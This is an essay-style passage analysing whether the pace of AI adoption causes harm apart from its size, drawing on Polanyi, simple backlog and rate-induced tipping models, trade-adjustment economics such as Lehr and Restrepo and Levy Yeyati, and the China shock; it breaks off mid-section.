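# Does the Speed of AI Change Cause Harm Apart from Its Size?

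## What does it mean to say that speed, and not size, does the harm?

The idea that a change can do harm by arriving too quickly, apart from any harm done by its size, is old in economic history. Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, a study of how the market economy took hold in England, wrote that "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". People now make the same claim about artificial intelligence, worrying that it will reach workplaces, courts and computer networks faster than anyone can prepare. Some of them want to pace AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop and release it, or how fast people adopt it, without necessarily limiting how far it goes. Whether pacing makes sense depends a good deal on exactly what the claim means and whether Polanyi was right.

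Polanyi's example was the enclosures. From the late fifteenth century, English lords hedged off open fields and village commons, and turned much of the plowland into sheep pasture. Polanyi did not think this was a mistake in the long run, since enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land and the wool gave work to some of the tenants who had lost their fields. But in the meantime landlords tore down houses and villages emptied. The Crown fought enclosure almost continuously from the 1490s to the 1640s and failed to stop it. Polanyi argued that laws that fail to stop a change may still be useful if they slow it, which nineteenth-century historians had overlooked when they called these laws useless. Slower enclosure gave families who had lost their land more time to find a living somewhere else. Whether they managed it depended, in Polanyi's phrase, on "the relative rates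 of change and adjustment".

Polanyi's argument is stronger as reasoning than as history. He concedes that the laws never seriously obstructed enclosure. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and a single furrow driven across a pasture was sometimes enough to escape the penalty. Yet two pages later he says that England avoided grave damage only because of the Crown's policy. Both could be true if the laws slowed enclosure a little, but he gives no figure for how fast it went or how fast it would have gone without them. The Crown also gave relief to people who had lost their land, which helped them adapt but didn't slow enclosure. On this evidence, the claim that speed does the harm is a hypothesis, though a clear one, and recent writing on AI tends to treat it that way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), about AI systems that help build more capable successors,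 calls it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of technological change, and mentions the China shock (the rapid rise of Chinese manufactured imports from the 1990s) as a case that some economists read this way.

### Size, rate and backlog

The size of a change is how much is different once the change is complete, such as the share of tasks that machines have taken over. Its rate, also called its speed or pace here, is how much of the change arrives per unit of time. The backlog is the part of the change that has arrived but that nobody has yet adapted to. If a port replaces 400 dockers with cranes, and 250 of the dockers have settled into other work, the size of the change is 400 and the backlog is 150. The adaptation rate is the share of the backlog that people or institutions clear per unit of time, whether by retraining, moving house, rewriting a rule or installing a safeguard.

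An adjustment cost is the cost of moving from one arrangement to another, as distinct from the cost of being in either. A docker's months without pay are an adjustment cost. If the docker then earns less for the next twenty years because there is no work for dockers in the new economy, that loss is a cost of the new arrangement, and a slower change would only have postponed it.

A backlog is not always a harm, either. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) examines the gap between the deployment of robots and other AI-controlled machines and the slower response of public institutions. Liu calls that gap "a risk multiplier rather than a substitute for the underlying harms". That seems right, because it matters little if regulators are years behind on a product that hurts nobody.

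"AI is moving fast" can also refer to invention, release or adoption, each of which has its own speed. A laboratory might build a system in March, start selling it in September, and wait ten years for most hospitals to rely on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the disagreement about how fast adoption will be. Those who expect it to be fast think very capable systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect it to be slow point to regulatory approval, liability, infrastructure and the work of reorganizing a firm. They also object to measuring adoption by sign-ups, because someone can open an account without changing how a business runs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity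 and the internet, transformative technologies that they still call normal.

Which speed matters depends on the harm. A translator loses work when clients adopt a system, but a criminal can use the same system once it is released. The people who supervise a system inside the laboratory need to be ready when it is invented.

The speed of change is different from the speed at which a machine operates. A pocket calculator is much faster than a clerk, but the rate of change is zero in an office that has used the same calculators for thirty years. An AI system that drafts a contract in ten seconds may spread through law firms over one year or over forty. Its operating speed may well make the change larger, because firms will find more uses for it. In some settings, such as an attack on a computer network, operating speed can also do damage directly. But people who complain about the pace of AI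 usually mean how quickly it is arriving.

The gap between AI and the law does not necessarily grow just because AI changes more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why the gap need not widen, even if consequential new capabilities reach users every three months and assessing and answering each one takes nine. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior, or a company may hold a system back until the controls are ready. The size of each step also matters, and comparing months with years measures only the time between steps. The gap is sure to widen only if capability is growing faster than control, with both measured on the same scale.

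### A model of the backlog

A small model shows what speed can and cannot do. Suppose a change of size D arrives evenly over T years, so that its rate is r = D/T. Each year people and institutions close a share k of whatever backlog B they face. The backlog grows by what arrives and shrinks by what they absorb:

dB/dt = r − kB

Starting from zero, the backlog after t years is (r/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) for as long as the change is still arriving. It climbs quickly at first and then more slowly, because a larger backlog means that people absorb more of it each year. It peaks on the day the change is complete, at

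(r/k)(1 − e^(−kT))

and from then on it dwindles toward nothing.

Let D be 100, in any unit, such as thousands of jobs, and let k be 0.1, so that people close about a tenth of the gap each year. Half of any backlog left when the change ends is then gone in about seven years. If the change takes 5 years, it arrives at 20 a year and the backlog peaks at about 79. If it takes 20 years, it arrives at 5 a year and the backlog peaks at about 43, so slowing the change by a factor of four nearly halves the peak.

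But the backlog added up over all the years is 1,000 in both the fast and slow cases. In general this total is D/k, which does not depend on T. The backlog starts and ends at zero, so everything that arrived (D) must equal everything that people absorbed (k times the total backlog). If the backlog consists of displaced workers, the total is the number of years they spend between jobs, and each worker waits ten years on average, whenever the displacement comes. A fast change makes many workers wait at the same time, while a slow one makes fewer wait at any moment but over a longer period.

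So if harm is simply proportional to the backlog, speed makes no difference. This surprising result challenges the view that faster change obviously hurts more, though discounting gives that view some support. If harm counts for 3% less with each year of delay, the total is about 714 in the fast case and about 578 in the slow case, because the harm comes earlier in the fast case. But any good the change does also comes earlier, so discounting alone is a weak reason to prefer the slow case.

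A better answer is that harm may grow faster than the backlog. Economists call a cost convex when it more than doubles as the amount handled at one time doubles. One laid-off machinist in a town can take the vacancy at the next workshop, while a thousand of them are competing for the same few vacancies, and the shops where they spent their wages are closing as well. Suppose, then, that harm in each year is proportional to the square of the backlog. The total over all time works out at (r/k²) × (D − peak), which is about 42,600 in the fast case and 28,400 in the slow one. The same change now does 50% more harm by coming four times as fast. (The reasons for expecting costs to have this shape are a matter for economic theory.)

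Or there may be a breaking point. A hospital with fifty beds has nowhere to put a fifty-first patient. If the limit in the model is a backlog of 50, the fast change pushes the backlog past it just before the end of year three and keeps it there until the middle of year ten. Under the slow change, the backlog never reaches the limit. A change arriving at 5 units a year can never push the backlog to 50, however long it continues, because the backlog only approaches r/k, which is 5/0.1 = 50. To keep the backlog under the limit, a change of 100 units has to be spread over about sixteen years or more.

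Size still affects the peak. If the change doubles to 200 but arrives at the same fast rate, it takes ten years, and the peak rises from 79 to about 126. The table shows all four combinations of size and rate, with k held at 0.1.

| Case | Size | Years | Rate per year | Peak backlog | Total backlog | Total of squared backlog | Passes 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and fast | 100 | 5 | 20 | 79 | 1,000 | 42,600 | Yes |
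| Small and slow | 100 | 20 | 5 | 43 | 1,000 | 28,400 | No |
| Large and fast | 200 | 10 | 20 | 126 | 2,000 | 147,200 | Yes |
| Large and slow | 200 | 40 | 5 | 49 | 2,000 | 75,500 | No |

On the squared measure, size affects the harm more than speed does. Making the small change four times as fast raises the harm by half, but doubling its size at the fast rate multiplies the harm by about three and a half. Speed alone decides whether a change does harm only if the system has a breaking point that the change passes when fast but not when slow. With a limit of 30, all four changes break the system. With a limit of 90, the small change is safe at either speed, and of the two fast changes only the large one does damage.

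The shakiest assumption is that k, the adaptation rate, stays fixed. Joseph Stiglitz, in a foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, argues that rapid transformation destroys old safety nets before people have built new ones. In that case, a fast change lowers k. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the total backlog rises from 1,000 to 2,000, and speed does harm even when harm is only proportional to the backlog. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for something similar in an extension of its model, where a dangerous technology can become safe, for example through new rules or safety research, but the chance of this may fall as the technology spreads. Speed could also raise k. Legislators who ignored a problem for a decade sometimes act within weeks once it becomes an emergency, and if k rises enough under pressure, a fast change could leave a smaller total backlog than a slow one. The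 model does not determine which effect is stronger, and the answer will differ between a parliament, a labor market and a team of software engineers.

In the model, the two parts of the Crown's policy have different effects. Slowing a change lowers r, while relief and retraining, if they work, raise k. Halving r and doubling k both halve r/k, the ceiling on the backlog. But doubling k also halves the total backlog, from 1,000 to 500, while slowing the change leaves that total the same. Someone who cares mainly about the ordinary, proportional kind of harm should therefore fund adaptation before asking for delay.

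### Rate-induced tipping

The breaking point in the model above is an assumption. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things such as climates and ecosystems change over time, shows how such a point can arise. It also gives the most exact sense in which speed alone can cause a failure.

People usually picture a tipping point as a critical level. For example, the underwater plants in a clear lake die off once nutrients pass a certain concentration, however slowly the nutrients build up. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguished this from two other ways a system can tip. Random shocks can knock it out of a stable state, or the pressure on it can change too fast. They call the latter rate-induced tipping. The system has a stable state at every level of the pressure, but that state shifts as the pressure changes, and the system fails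 to keep up with it.

*Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates rate-induced tipping with a ball resting in a valley next to a hill. The pressure slides the whole landscape sideways without making the valley shallower. If the landscape slides slowly, the ball rolls along with the valley floor. If it slides quickly, the hilltop passes under the ball before the ball has had time to move, and the ball rolls down the far side. Yet if the landscape were held still at any point in the slide, a ball placed in the valley would stay there.

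The simplest model in Ashwin and colleagues' paper is the same as the backlog model. A system moves toward a shifting equilibrium, closing a fixed share k of the gap per unit of time. If the equilibrium moves at a steady rate r, the gap settles at r/k. The system tips if the gap reaches a set distance R, the "tipping radius", so it is safe as long as r is less than k times R. With k at 0.1 and R at 50, the critical rate is 5 a year. The slow cases in the table run at exactly that rate. Because they start with no backlog, their backlog approaches 50 but would never reach it, however long the change went on.

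They also compared different speeds of change in a simple model of a planet's temperature. They varied how fast the numbers that govern how much sunlight the planet reflects moved between the same two sets of values, so the size of the change was the same in every run. With the speed setting at 0.18 per year, the temperature moved away from its equilibrium and then returned. At 0.19, it ran away and did not come back.

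*Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) points out that a system can have a critical rate of change without having a critical level. Anyone monitoring such a system would get no warning from knowing how far the pressure had gone. They would need to know how fast the pressure was changing and how fast the system could follow.

Even in the clearest cases of failure by speed, how fast is too fast depends on the size of the change. In the examples that Ritchie and colleagues examined, the landscape has to slide far enough for the new hilltop to lie beyond the ball's old resting place. A smaller shift is harmless at any speed. Beyond that minimum, a larger shift lowers the critical rate.

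Slower change is not always safer. Ritchie and colleagues note that a system can pass a critical level unharmed if it does not stay there long, which favors speed. But they also show that reversing the pressure too quickly to save a system nearing a critical level can itself tip the system. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review of the ecological work, adds that if a system starts in a cycle or a chaotic state, the critical rate may be less sharp, and the danger may even fall over some range as the rate rises.

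It is unclear how much of this carries over to societies. Ashwin and colleagues list economics and the social sciences among the fields where the idea might apply, but their own examples are equations, in which a researcher can change the speed and hold everything else still. Nobody has measured a tipping radius for a labor market or a court system, or established that either has one. The mathematics shows that speed can matter by itself, but doesn't settle whether it does in any given case.

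### How to tell speed from its companions

Attributing damage to speed requires comparing changes of equal size that happen at different speeds. Biologists have done something close to this. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes an experiment in Benjamin Kerr's laboratory that exposed bacteria to a high concentration of antibiotic either gradually or all at once. Under gradual exposure, some lineages acquired one mutation that helped at lower doses, then a second that let them survive the high one. Populations put straight into the high concentration could not take this two-step path. Both groups faced the same final concentration, but the sudden change removed the time at lower doses when the first mutation was useful by itself.

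Comparisons this clean are rare in human affairs, because fast changes tend to have other problems. Three of these problems in particular can be mistaken for speed.

Harm that seems to come from speed may come partly from surprise. A factory that closes in a single day after three years' notice may do less damage than one that lays people off over three years without ever admitting that it will close. The one-day closure is faster, but the notice gave people time to prepare. Surprise also complicates an everyday example from Ritchie and colleagues. After a football semi-final in 1990, electricity demand in England jumped and the national grid came close to a blackout. The grid's managers had prepared for high demand, so Ritchie and colleagues attribute the near miss to how fast demand rose rather than how high. But they also report that the managers had not foreseen extra time and penalties.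 An equally steep surge at the expected minute might have caused no trouble, so it is hard to say how much of the near miss was due to the speed of the surge and how much to its unexpected timing.

A comparison of fast and slow change can rule out surprise and still leave people with things to learn. *Technology Speed Limits* gives two reasons for scaling up a technology slowly: people learn whether it is harmful before much depends on it, and they gain time to reduce the harm. The learning is an effect of speed if people know equally little at the start of the fast and the slow rollout. If only the fast change came as a surprise, the comparison mixes the effect of surprise with the effect of speed.

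Concentration can also be mistaken for speed. The same number of lost jobs does more damage in one town than across a country if doubling the losses in a place more than doubles the harm. If the small, fast change in the table is divided equally among ten places, each with its own adaptation rate of 0.1, the total of squared backlog falls from 42,600 to about 4,260. The slow change, left in one place, gives 28,400. On these numbers, spreading a change across places reduces harm far more than spreading it over time. A researcher who compared a fast change in one region with a slow change across many would therefore attribute to speed an effect that came mostly from geography.

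Irreversible damage counts as a harm of speed when going fast is what makes it permanent, as when the ball rolls over the hill and stays there. Draining a wetland is different, because doing it over thirty years leaves the same dry field as doing it over three. If the complaint is that the wetland is gone, speed didn't cause the harm, although a slower project might have given someone the chance to object halfway.

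For each piece of evidence about AI, or about the earlier changes that people compare it with, the question is whether the same change would have done less harm if it had taken longer but had been just as well foreseen, as widespread and as easy to undo.

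## When does economic theory say that a slower change costs less?

Suppose a mining company is closing one pit and has to move 100 workers to another. If moving x workers in a year costs x squared, then moving all 100 at once costs 10,000, while moving 10 a year for ten years costs 100 a year, or 1,000 in total. The cost might be convex like this because the company soon runs short of empty houses and experienced trainers, and has to pay more for each extra one. If every move costs the same however many others happen that year, the cost is linear and spreading the moves out saves nothing. In that case, if the company also has to run a relocation office until the last worker has moved, spreading the moves out costs more than making them all at once.

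In *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, Mussa (1984) concluded that convex adjustment costs alone give a government that has decided to drop its tariffs no reason to do so slowly, even though such costs seem to favor slower change. Dropping the tariffs pushes workers and machines out of the industries that the tariffs protected.

### Why convex costs are not enough

Waiting also has a cost. Suppose each worker produces 4 more a year at the new pit than at the old one. Moving 10 workers a year then costs 2,800, made up of 1,000 for the moves and 1,800 in lost production, since the second group waits a year, the third group two years, and so on. The company can lower the total to 2,470 by moving 19 workers in the first year, 17 in the second, and so on down to one in the tenth. The moves then cost 1,330 and the waiting 1,140, and no other schedule has a lower total.

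The company will choose this schedule on its own, because it pays for the moves and keeps the extra production. Interfering raises the total cost. For example, if a tariff on coal protects the old pit, so that the company gains only 2 a year from each move while the country gains 4, the company will take fourteen years to complete the moves.

The same point holds for a whole economy in Mussa's model. There are two industries, and shifting machines or skills from one to the other uses labor. The faster the shift, the more labor each extra unit takes. A planner who wanted the most valuable output over time would therefore shift them gradually. Their owners would do the same, provided that they correctly foresee what they will earn in each industry and bear the full cost of moving. Under these conditions, if the tariff is removed overnight, the economy still takes years to adjust, and it does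 so at the right pace. Removing the tariff slowly weakens the owners' incentive to move and makes the adjustment too slow.

This result fails if people do not bear the full cost of moving. Suppose the 100 miners make their own arrangements, and everyone who moves in a given year pays an equal share of that year's cost. If they all go at once, each pays 100, but the last one to join raises the total by 199. Each miner ignores the extra cost to the others, so too many go early. About 26 leave in the first year, and all have left by the seventh. A government could help in this case by slowing the moves.

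| Who sets the pace | Moves in first year | Years taken | Cost of moves | Production lost by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes at once | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ten go each year | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| Company with all the costs and gains | 19 | 10 | 1,330 | 1,140 | 2,470 |
| Company with half the gain | 14 | 14 | 940 | 1,690 | 2,630 |
| Workers who share the cost equally | 26 | 7 | 1,880 | 750 | 2,630 |

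Separate workers choose the wrong pace when they wait in a queue or share a crowded service and nobody charges them for the crowding they add. Convex costs alone do not cause this. If landlords and trainers raise their prices until every mover pays what the last mover costs, the miners will again choose the right pace, although the landlords will get rich.

Mussa considers other distortions, which can favor either slower or faster reform. Workers who expect today's wages to last forever leave a declining industry too quickly, because they do not foresee that the pay gap will narrow as others move. This is a reason for gradual reform. Income tax is a reason for faster reform, because someone who keeps only 70% of any extra earnings has too little reason to move. The government should therefore speed up the adjustment, even by temporarily subsidizing imports. Unemployment could favor various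 schedules, depending on how strongly joblessness in one industry drives people into others, but Mussa doubted whether there is a stable relationship of that kind.

Mussa argues that the only general reason to reform gradually is concern for the people who lose from reform. Gradual reform reduces their losses but makes the adjustment less efficient. The loss of efficiency may be small when an industry shrinks mainly because its plants wear out and its skilled workers retire. In that case, there may be little to gain from reforming faster than is needed to deter new investors and trainees.

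### Promising to go slowly

A gradual plan affects people's choices as soon as the government announces it. If the government promises five more years of protection, a worker may decide to stay in a declining industry, or a school leaver may decide to join it.

*Phasing In and Phasing Out Protectionism with Costly Adjustment of Labour* (Karp and Paul, 1994) models workers who bear less than the full social cost of moving, so too many want to move at once. Promising a future tariff helps by keeping some of them where they are for now. If the government can commit to a plan, its best option is to gradually raise protection and then gradually remove it, rather than steadily reduce it as advocates of gradualism usually recommend. If it cannot commit, the outcome is free trade from the start.

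Karp and Paul returned to the problem in *Labour Adjustment and Gradual Reform* and reached a different answer. In this model, the government lowers protection gradually whether or not it can commit to future policy, because gradual reform reduces unemployment. They warn that this result is sensitive to their assumptions. Since their two fairly similar models produced different schedules, it would be unwise to put much faith in any exact schedule.

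Gradualism can also make sense when adjustment costs are linear. *Adjustment costs and gradual trade liberalization* (1999) is about two large countries that agree to lower their tariffs against each other, where each keeps to the agreement only if doing so is in its own interest. The most cooperative path that both will follow is generally gradual. Spreading out the tariff cuts does not reduce adjustment costs in this case, so the slow pace must come from what each country can trust the other to do.

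### Taxing a machine and inventing it later

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) tried to quantify Mussa's argument about the losers and extended it from trade to automation. They model the economy as a set of islands, each of which is a kind of job or part of an industry, such as data entry or low-cost clothing. At the start, every worker earns the same wage. Then a machine or a foreign supplier becomes able to do the work of some islands, and it gets cheaper each year.

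No employer will pay a worker more than the machine costs, so wages on the disrupted islands fall with the machine's price. Wages elsewhere rise because the economy can now produce more. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a constant rate, which reflects the time needed to find another job or learn another skill. If the rate is α, the share of workers still there after t years is e^(−αt). At 2.7% a year, about three-quarters are still on their island after ten years, and it takes 26 years for half of them to leave (not counting those who retire).

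Because the rate is constant, a worker's chance of moving does not depend on how many others are trying to move, so the model has no crowding and no convex cost of moving. Speed still does harm because people suffer more from losing the second half of their income than from losing the first. A fast change affects most workers before they have moved, and some of them become very poor for a while.

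The government can soften this by taxing the machine. Suppose the machine does a job for $80. A 5% tax raises the cost to $84, and the wage on that island rises to match. The government collects $4 on every job the machine does and shares the money out. Some firms will put off buying worthwhile machines, but this does little damage if the tax is small, because a small tax only stops purchases that were barely worth making.

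If there is no tax but slower invention means the machine still costs $84, workers get the same $84. But nobody collects the extra $4, because it goes to the additional resources used on each job. This is why Lehr and Restrepo find that some temporary tax on adoption is always worthwhile, while slower technological progress may or may not be. Once the best tax is in place, faster progress is always better, because the government can use the tax to give workers the same protection as slower invention and keep the revenue.

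Lehr and Restrepo used wages to estimate how quickly workers move to other jobs. In the United States, people who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16% slower income growth by 2007 than comparable workers. That was about 70% of the fall in relative pay in routine occupations. These people would have avoided more of that fall if leaving had been easy, so few can have left. The method gives a reallocation rate of 2.7% a year for routine jobs and 1.8% for industries that faced Chinese imports. Because it infers these rates from pay rather than counting job changes, anything else that held down these workers' pay would make them look less mobile than they were.

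The table shows Lehr and Restrepo's calculations for these two cases and for a trade reform in Colombia. They measure welfare as the percentage change in consumption that would leave people equally well off.

| | US routine jobs, from 1985 | Chinese imports to the US, from 1991 | Colombian tariff reform, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocation rate per year | 2.7% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Disrupted share of the workforce | about 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
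| Effect on disrupted workers, without the best policy | −1% to −3% | −10% to −12% | −10% to −12% |
| Effect on everyone else, without the best policy | +8% | +0.6% | +2.4% |
| What the best policy gives disrupted workers | 2 to 4 points | 1 to 3 points | 1 to 2 points |
| What it costs everyone else | 1 to 2 points | 0.01 to 0.05 points | 0.1 to 0.2 points |

For routine jobs, the best policy is a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, which falls to 1% by 2020 under the fastest phase-out considered. For Chinese imports, the best policy is a tax of 5% to 10% between 1991 and 2000, which falls to 1% by 2005 under the fastest phase-out.

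They also asked what would have happened if the technology itself had advanced at half the speed and ended up in the same place. Even without taxes, overall welfare in the United States would have been 0.42% lower in the case of routine jobs and 0.05% lower in the case of Chinese imports. Slower progress would have helped the disrupted workers, but not by enough to offset the losses to everyone else. Someone who wants to slow AI down for the sake of workers therefore needs to say whether they mean its invention or its adoption, because on these estimates the harm to workers justifies taxing the use of a technology but not slowing its development.

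The tax helps workers partly by giving them notice. In the version of the model where workers can save and borrow, the best tax starts high enough to keep all the machines out for about five years. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this is equivalent to announcing the technology and committing to deploy it gradually later. Workers use those years to save and look for other jobs. A government that warned people early by some other means might get some of the same benefit without delaying the technology.

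Lehr and Restrepo consider two objections to the tax. The first is that the tax props up wages on a disrupted island, which gives workers less reason to leave. When they allow for this, the tax still starts high but disappears sooner, and in some versions the government ends up subsidizing automation by 2020, so that workers know there will be no point in staying. The second objection is that it would be better to give money to the people who lose. They agree, and there would be no case for the tax if the government could identify those people exactly, but that is hard to do. They cite an estimate that payments from the US program for workers displaced by trade rise by less than one cent for each dollar of income lost to trade.

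Lehr and Restrepo conclude that Colombia cut its tariffs too quickly. Its effective tariffs, which count surcharges and other barriers as well as the official rates, reached about 75% before 1990 and fell to about 25% across most of manufacturing by 1992. They find that the best policy would have cut the excess over the final level to between 6% and 14% at once, then reduced it gradually to between 1% and 5% by 2020. The speed of the actual reform would have been justified only if workers had left the disrupted industries at a rate of 20% a year, but the estimated rate was 3%.

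I would not lean on this too heavily.

The 3% rate rests on a single link between tariffs and industry wages, because Lehr and Restrepo had no data on what happened to displaced workers. Weighted by group size, disrupted workers also gain less from a slower reform than everyone else loses, so the case for it depends on giving extra weight to losses among the people hit hardest. A slower reform may also be hard to sustain politically. Colombia's government had planned a gradual reform, but it moved fast because it feared that firms would not believe in a gradual one and that opponents would stop it halfway. The model's timetable runs for thirty years, so several governments would have had to keep to it.

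### Workers who cannot borrow

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the market produces as much as it can, and the tax is there to help those who lose out. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that a government should slow automation even if it cares only about efficiency.

The argument starts from the fact that workers who lose their jobs to machines take time to find new work and cannot borrow much in the meantime. A displaced clerk who expects to earn a decent wage again in three years would like to spend some of that money now, but cannot borrow enough to do so.

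Suppose a firm can spend 100 on machines this year and get back 110 next year. Shareholders who could otherwise earn 5% will approve. A clerk who is behind on the rent would not, because they would give up 130 next year to have 100 today. Automation resembles this investment, because its costs come early and the gains in output build up only as displaced workers settle into other jobs. Firms weigh the present against the future as their shareholders do, and ignore how badly displaced workers need money during the transition. Firms therefore automate too fast, which is a reason for taxing automation, but only until the displaced workers have moved to other jobs.

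This fits Mussa's reasoning. He showed that the market sets the right pace if private costs and benefits match social ones, and limits on borrowing can keep them from matching.

In Beraja and Zorzi's calculations, the best policy slows automation by at least half. The gain is worth about 4% of consumption, or about 6% if the government also values redistribution. The case for delay is stronger if unemployment lasts longer or workers are less willing to change occupation. Giving $10,000 to each worker whose job is automated helps less than slowing automation does, because the money runs out before the transition ends, but the two policies work well together.

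The 4% is large and comes from a model that differs from Lehr and Restrepo's in many ways, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A clear weakness of the argument is that automation would no longer be too fast if the government could lend to displaced workers or support them until they found new jobs. Beraja and Zorzi think this is unlikely because such transfers are expensive and many people who qualify may not take them up.

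Other economists have proposed taxes on robots for different reasons. According to Lehr and Restrepo, Costinot and Werning favor a lasting tax to reduce permanent inequality, while Guerreiro and colleagues favor one that ends when the affected generation retires. Only a temporary tax concerns the speed of change. Some governments already have similar policies. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, the Swiss canton of Geneva taxes automated cashiers, and Nevada has an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. The US tax code, by contrast, favors automation.

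### A queue for retraining

Lehr and Restrepo say that retraining many people at once may be harder than retraining a few at a time, which they consider another important reason for gradualism but did not model. Levy Yeyati's working paper *Too Fast to Adjust* (February 2026) centers a model of AI and jobs on this possibility.

In the model, AI eventually takes over a fixed share of tasks, 35% in the main example, and only the speed varies. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Workers who lose their jobs begin to retrain. Each year about a fifth of those retraining find new work, while others leave the labor force for good. They are more likely to leave when many people are starting retraining compared with the number finishing, and when wages in the remaining jobs have fallen.

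Speed then makes a lasting difference. If AI takes about 29 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final reach, 93.2% of the working-age population is still in the labor force at the end, compared with 85.3% if it takes a little over four years. Levy Yeyati argues that firms will go too fast because the harm from the crowding they cause and from workers who never come back falls on others. At the speed he considers best, AI would go from 10% to 90% in about twelve years, compared with about five years at the market's speed.

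Faster adoption pushes more people out of the workforce for good only if it makes each displaced worker more likely to give up looking for work. If 20% of those waiting find work each year and 5% give up, whatever the conditions, then one displaced worker in five will eventually give up at any speed of adoption, just as the total in the backlog model was the same at any speed. Levy Yeyati assumes that faster adoption does make workers more likely to give up, and his other conclusions follow from that assumption.

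The assumption is reasonable, but he models it oddly. The paper describes retraining capacity as finite, yet a fixed share of those waiting finish each year, about 200 if 1,000 are waiting and about 2,000 if 10,000 are. A college with 200 places could not train 2,000 people. Doubling the number of displaced workers also doubles both the arrivals and the finishers, which leaves his measure of crowding unchanged. Faster growth in arrivals raises it. Apart from the effect on wages, then, speed but not size causes crowding in this model, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

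The general proof that adoption can be too fast also has a gap. One step requires every increase in speed to add at least some fixed amount to the cost of unemployment, however fast adoption already is. This is impossible because unemployment can never exceed the share of workers whose jobs AI takes. Its total discounted cost therefore has a ceiling, and further increases in speed must eventually add almost nothing. An ideal speed may still exist, but the case for it rests on the numerical example.

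The difference between the fast and slow cases in this example comes mainly from the penalty that Levy Yeyati attaches to leaving the labor force permanently, in addition to the lost output. Total labor income over a century is only 0.7% lower in the fast case, partly because the workers who remain are scarcer and earn more. He sets the penalty for permanent exit at five times the penalty for unemployment. There are good reasons to think that giving up on work for life is worse than a spell without a job, but he has no measurement to support the factor of five. In his table of sources, he says to choose the penalty to match the observed gap between the market's speed and the best speed. But nobody can observe the best speed, and the model is supposed to establish that gap.

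The market's speed is also less certain than the comparison suggests. Levy Yeyati calls his figure illustrative, and the range in his table, based on surveys of AI adoption, implies that AI would take between about seven and fifteen years to go from 10% to 90%. His best speed takes about twelve years, so the market could be going too fast or slightly too slowly.

Two simplifications bias Levy Yeyati's result toward delay. First, he leaves out that higher output from AI would raise demand for the remaining workers and support their wages. He acknowledges that this omission overstates both the number who quit and the case for intervening. Second, he initially assumes that no new kinds of work appear. When he relaxes this assumption, faster creation of new tasks raises the best speed of adoption, but only if there are many of them.

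The remaining argument is that speed could do lasting harm by itself if crowding makes displaced workers more likely to stop looking for work permanently. Only data can show whether crowding has this effect.

Levy Yeyati writes that the problem is "not a speed limit but a coordination problem" between the pace of adoption and the capacity to retrain, and he does not conclude that governments should limit the speed of adoption. Better retraining gets people out of the queue sooner, so fewer give up, without delaying the benefits of AI. It also raises the best speed of adoption, since the system can handle more people. He recommends building this capacity before job losses peak, because workers are most likely to give up when the queue is at its worst. He also recommends encouraging firms to retrain their own staff, who then never join the queue.

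This preference for retraining arises partly because the model's welfare calculation includes the output lost to slower adoption but not the cost of better retraining. Real programs cost money, and Beraja and Zorzi note that studies of them have found mixed results and some unintended effects. If doubling the rate at which people retrain were very expensive or impossible, slowing adoption would look better by comparison.

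*Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, April 2026) extends the model to a workforce with younger and older members. Older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up, so when more of the displaced workers are old, the best speed of adoption is lower and improving retraining does more good. But countries with older populations also spend more on pensions and health care, which leaves them less money for retraining.

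## Did the China shock do so much damage because it was fast?

The China shock is the best-studied case of a rich country absorbing a large change in about a decade. It eliminated well over a million American factory jobs and left many towns poorer for years, and people often cite it in arguments about the pace of AI. But the main studies compare places that faced a lot of Chinese competition with places that faced little, so they show that a bigger shock did more harm. They don't test whether the same shock would have done less harm over thirty years, and the evidence on that is indirect.

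### How fast the imports came

China began opening its economy to foreign trade and investment on a large scale in 1992. In 2000 the US Congress made normal trade relations with China permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The table combines export growth from *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) with American import figures from *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025).

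| | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's lead over the rest of the world in yearly growth of manufacturing exports | 8.2 points (1991–2001) | 8.4 points (2001–2010) | −0.4 points (2010–2018) |
| Chinese goods as a share of the manufactures Americans bought | 0.7% to 2.0% (1991–2000) | 2.0% to 7.9% (2000–2007) | roughly level |
| Average rise in that share per year | 0.14 points | 0.84 points | about zero |

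China's exports outgrew other countries' by nearly the same margin in each of the first two decades. But the Chinese share of American purchases rose about six times as fast in the second decade as in the first, partly because it started from a higher base.

The surge was also a surprise. In 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* listed China among the countries whose economies it expected to lag over the next 25 years. As Autor, Dorn and Hanson recall in *The China Shock* (2016), most economists around 2000 thought that trade had done little to reduce factory employment, and that workers who lost their jobs to imports could easily move to other regions. So neither workers nor government advisers had much reason to prepare, and some of the harm that looks like an effect of speed may have come from the surprise instead.

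### Comparing places by what they made

To measure the damage, Autor and colleagues divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. Each zone's exposure depends on which industries employed its workers before the surge:

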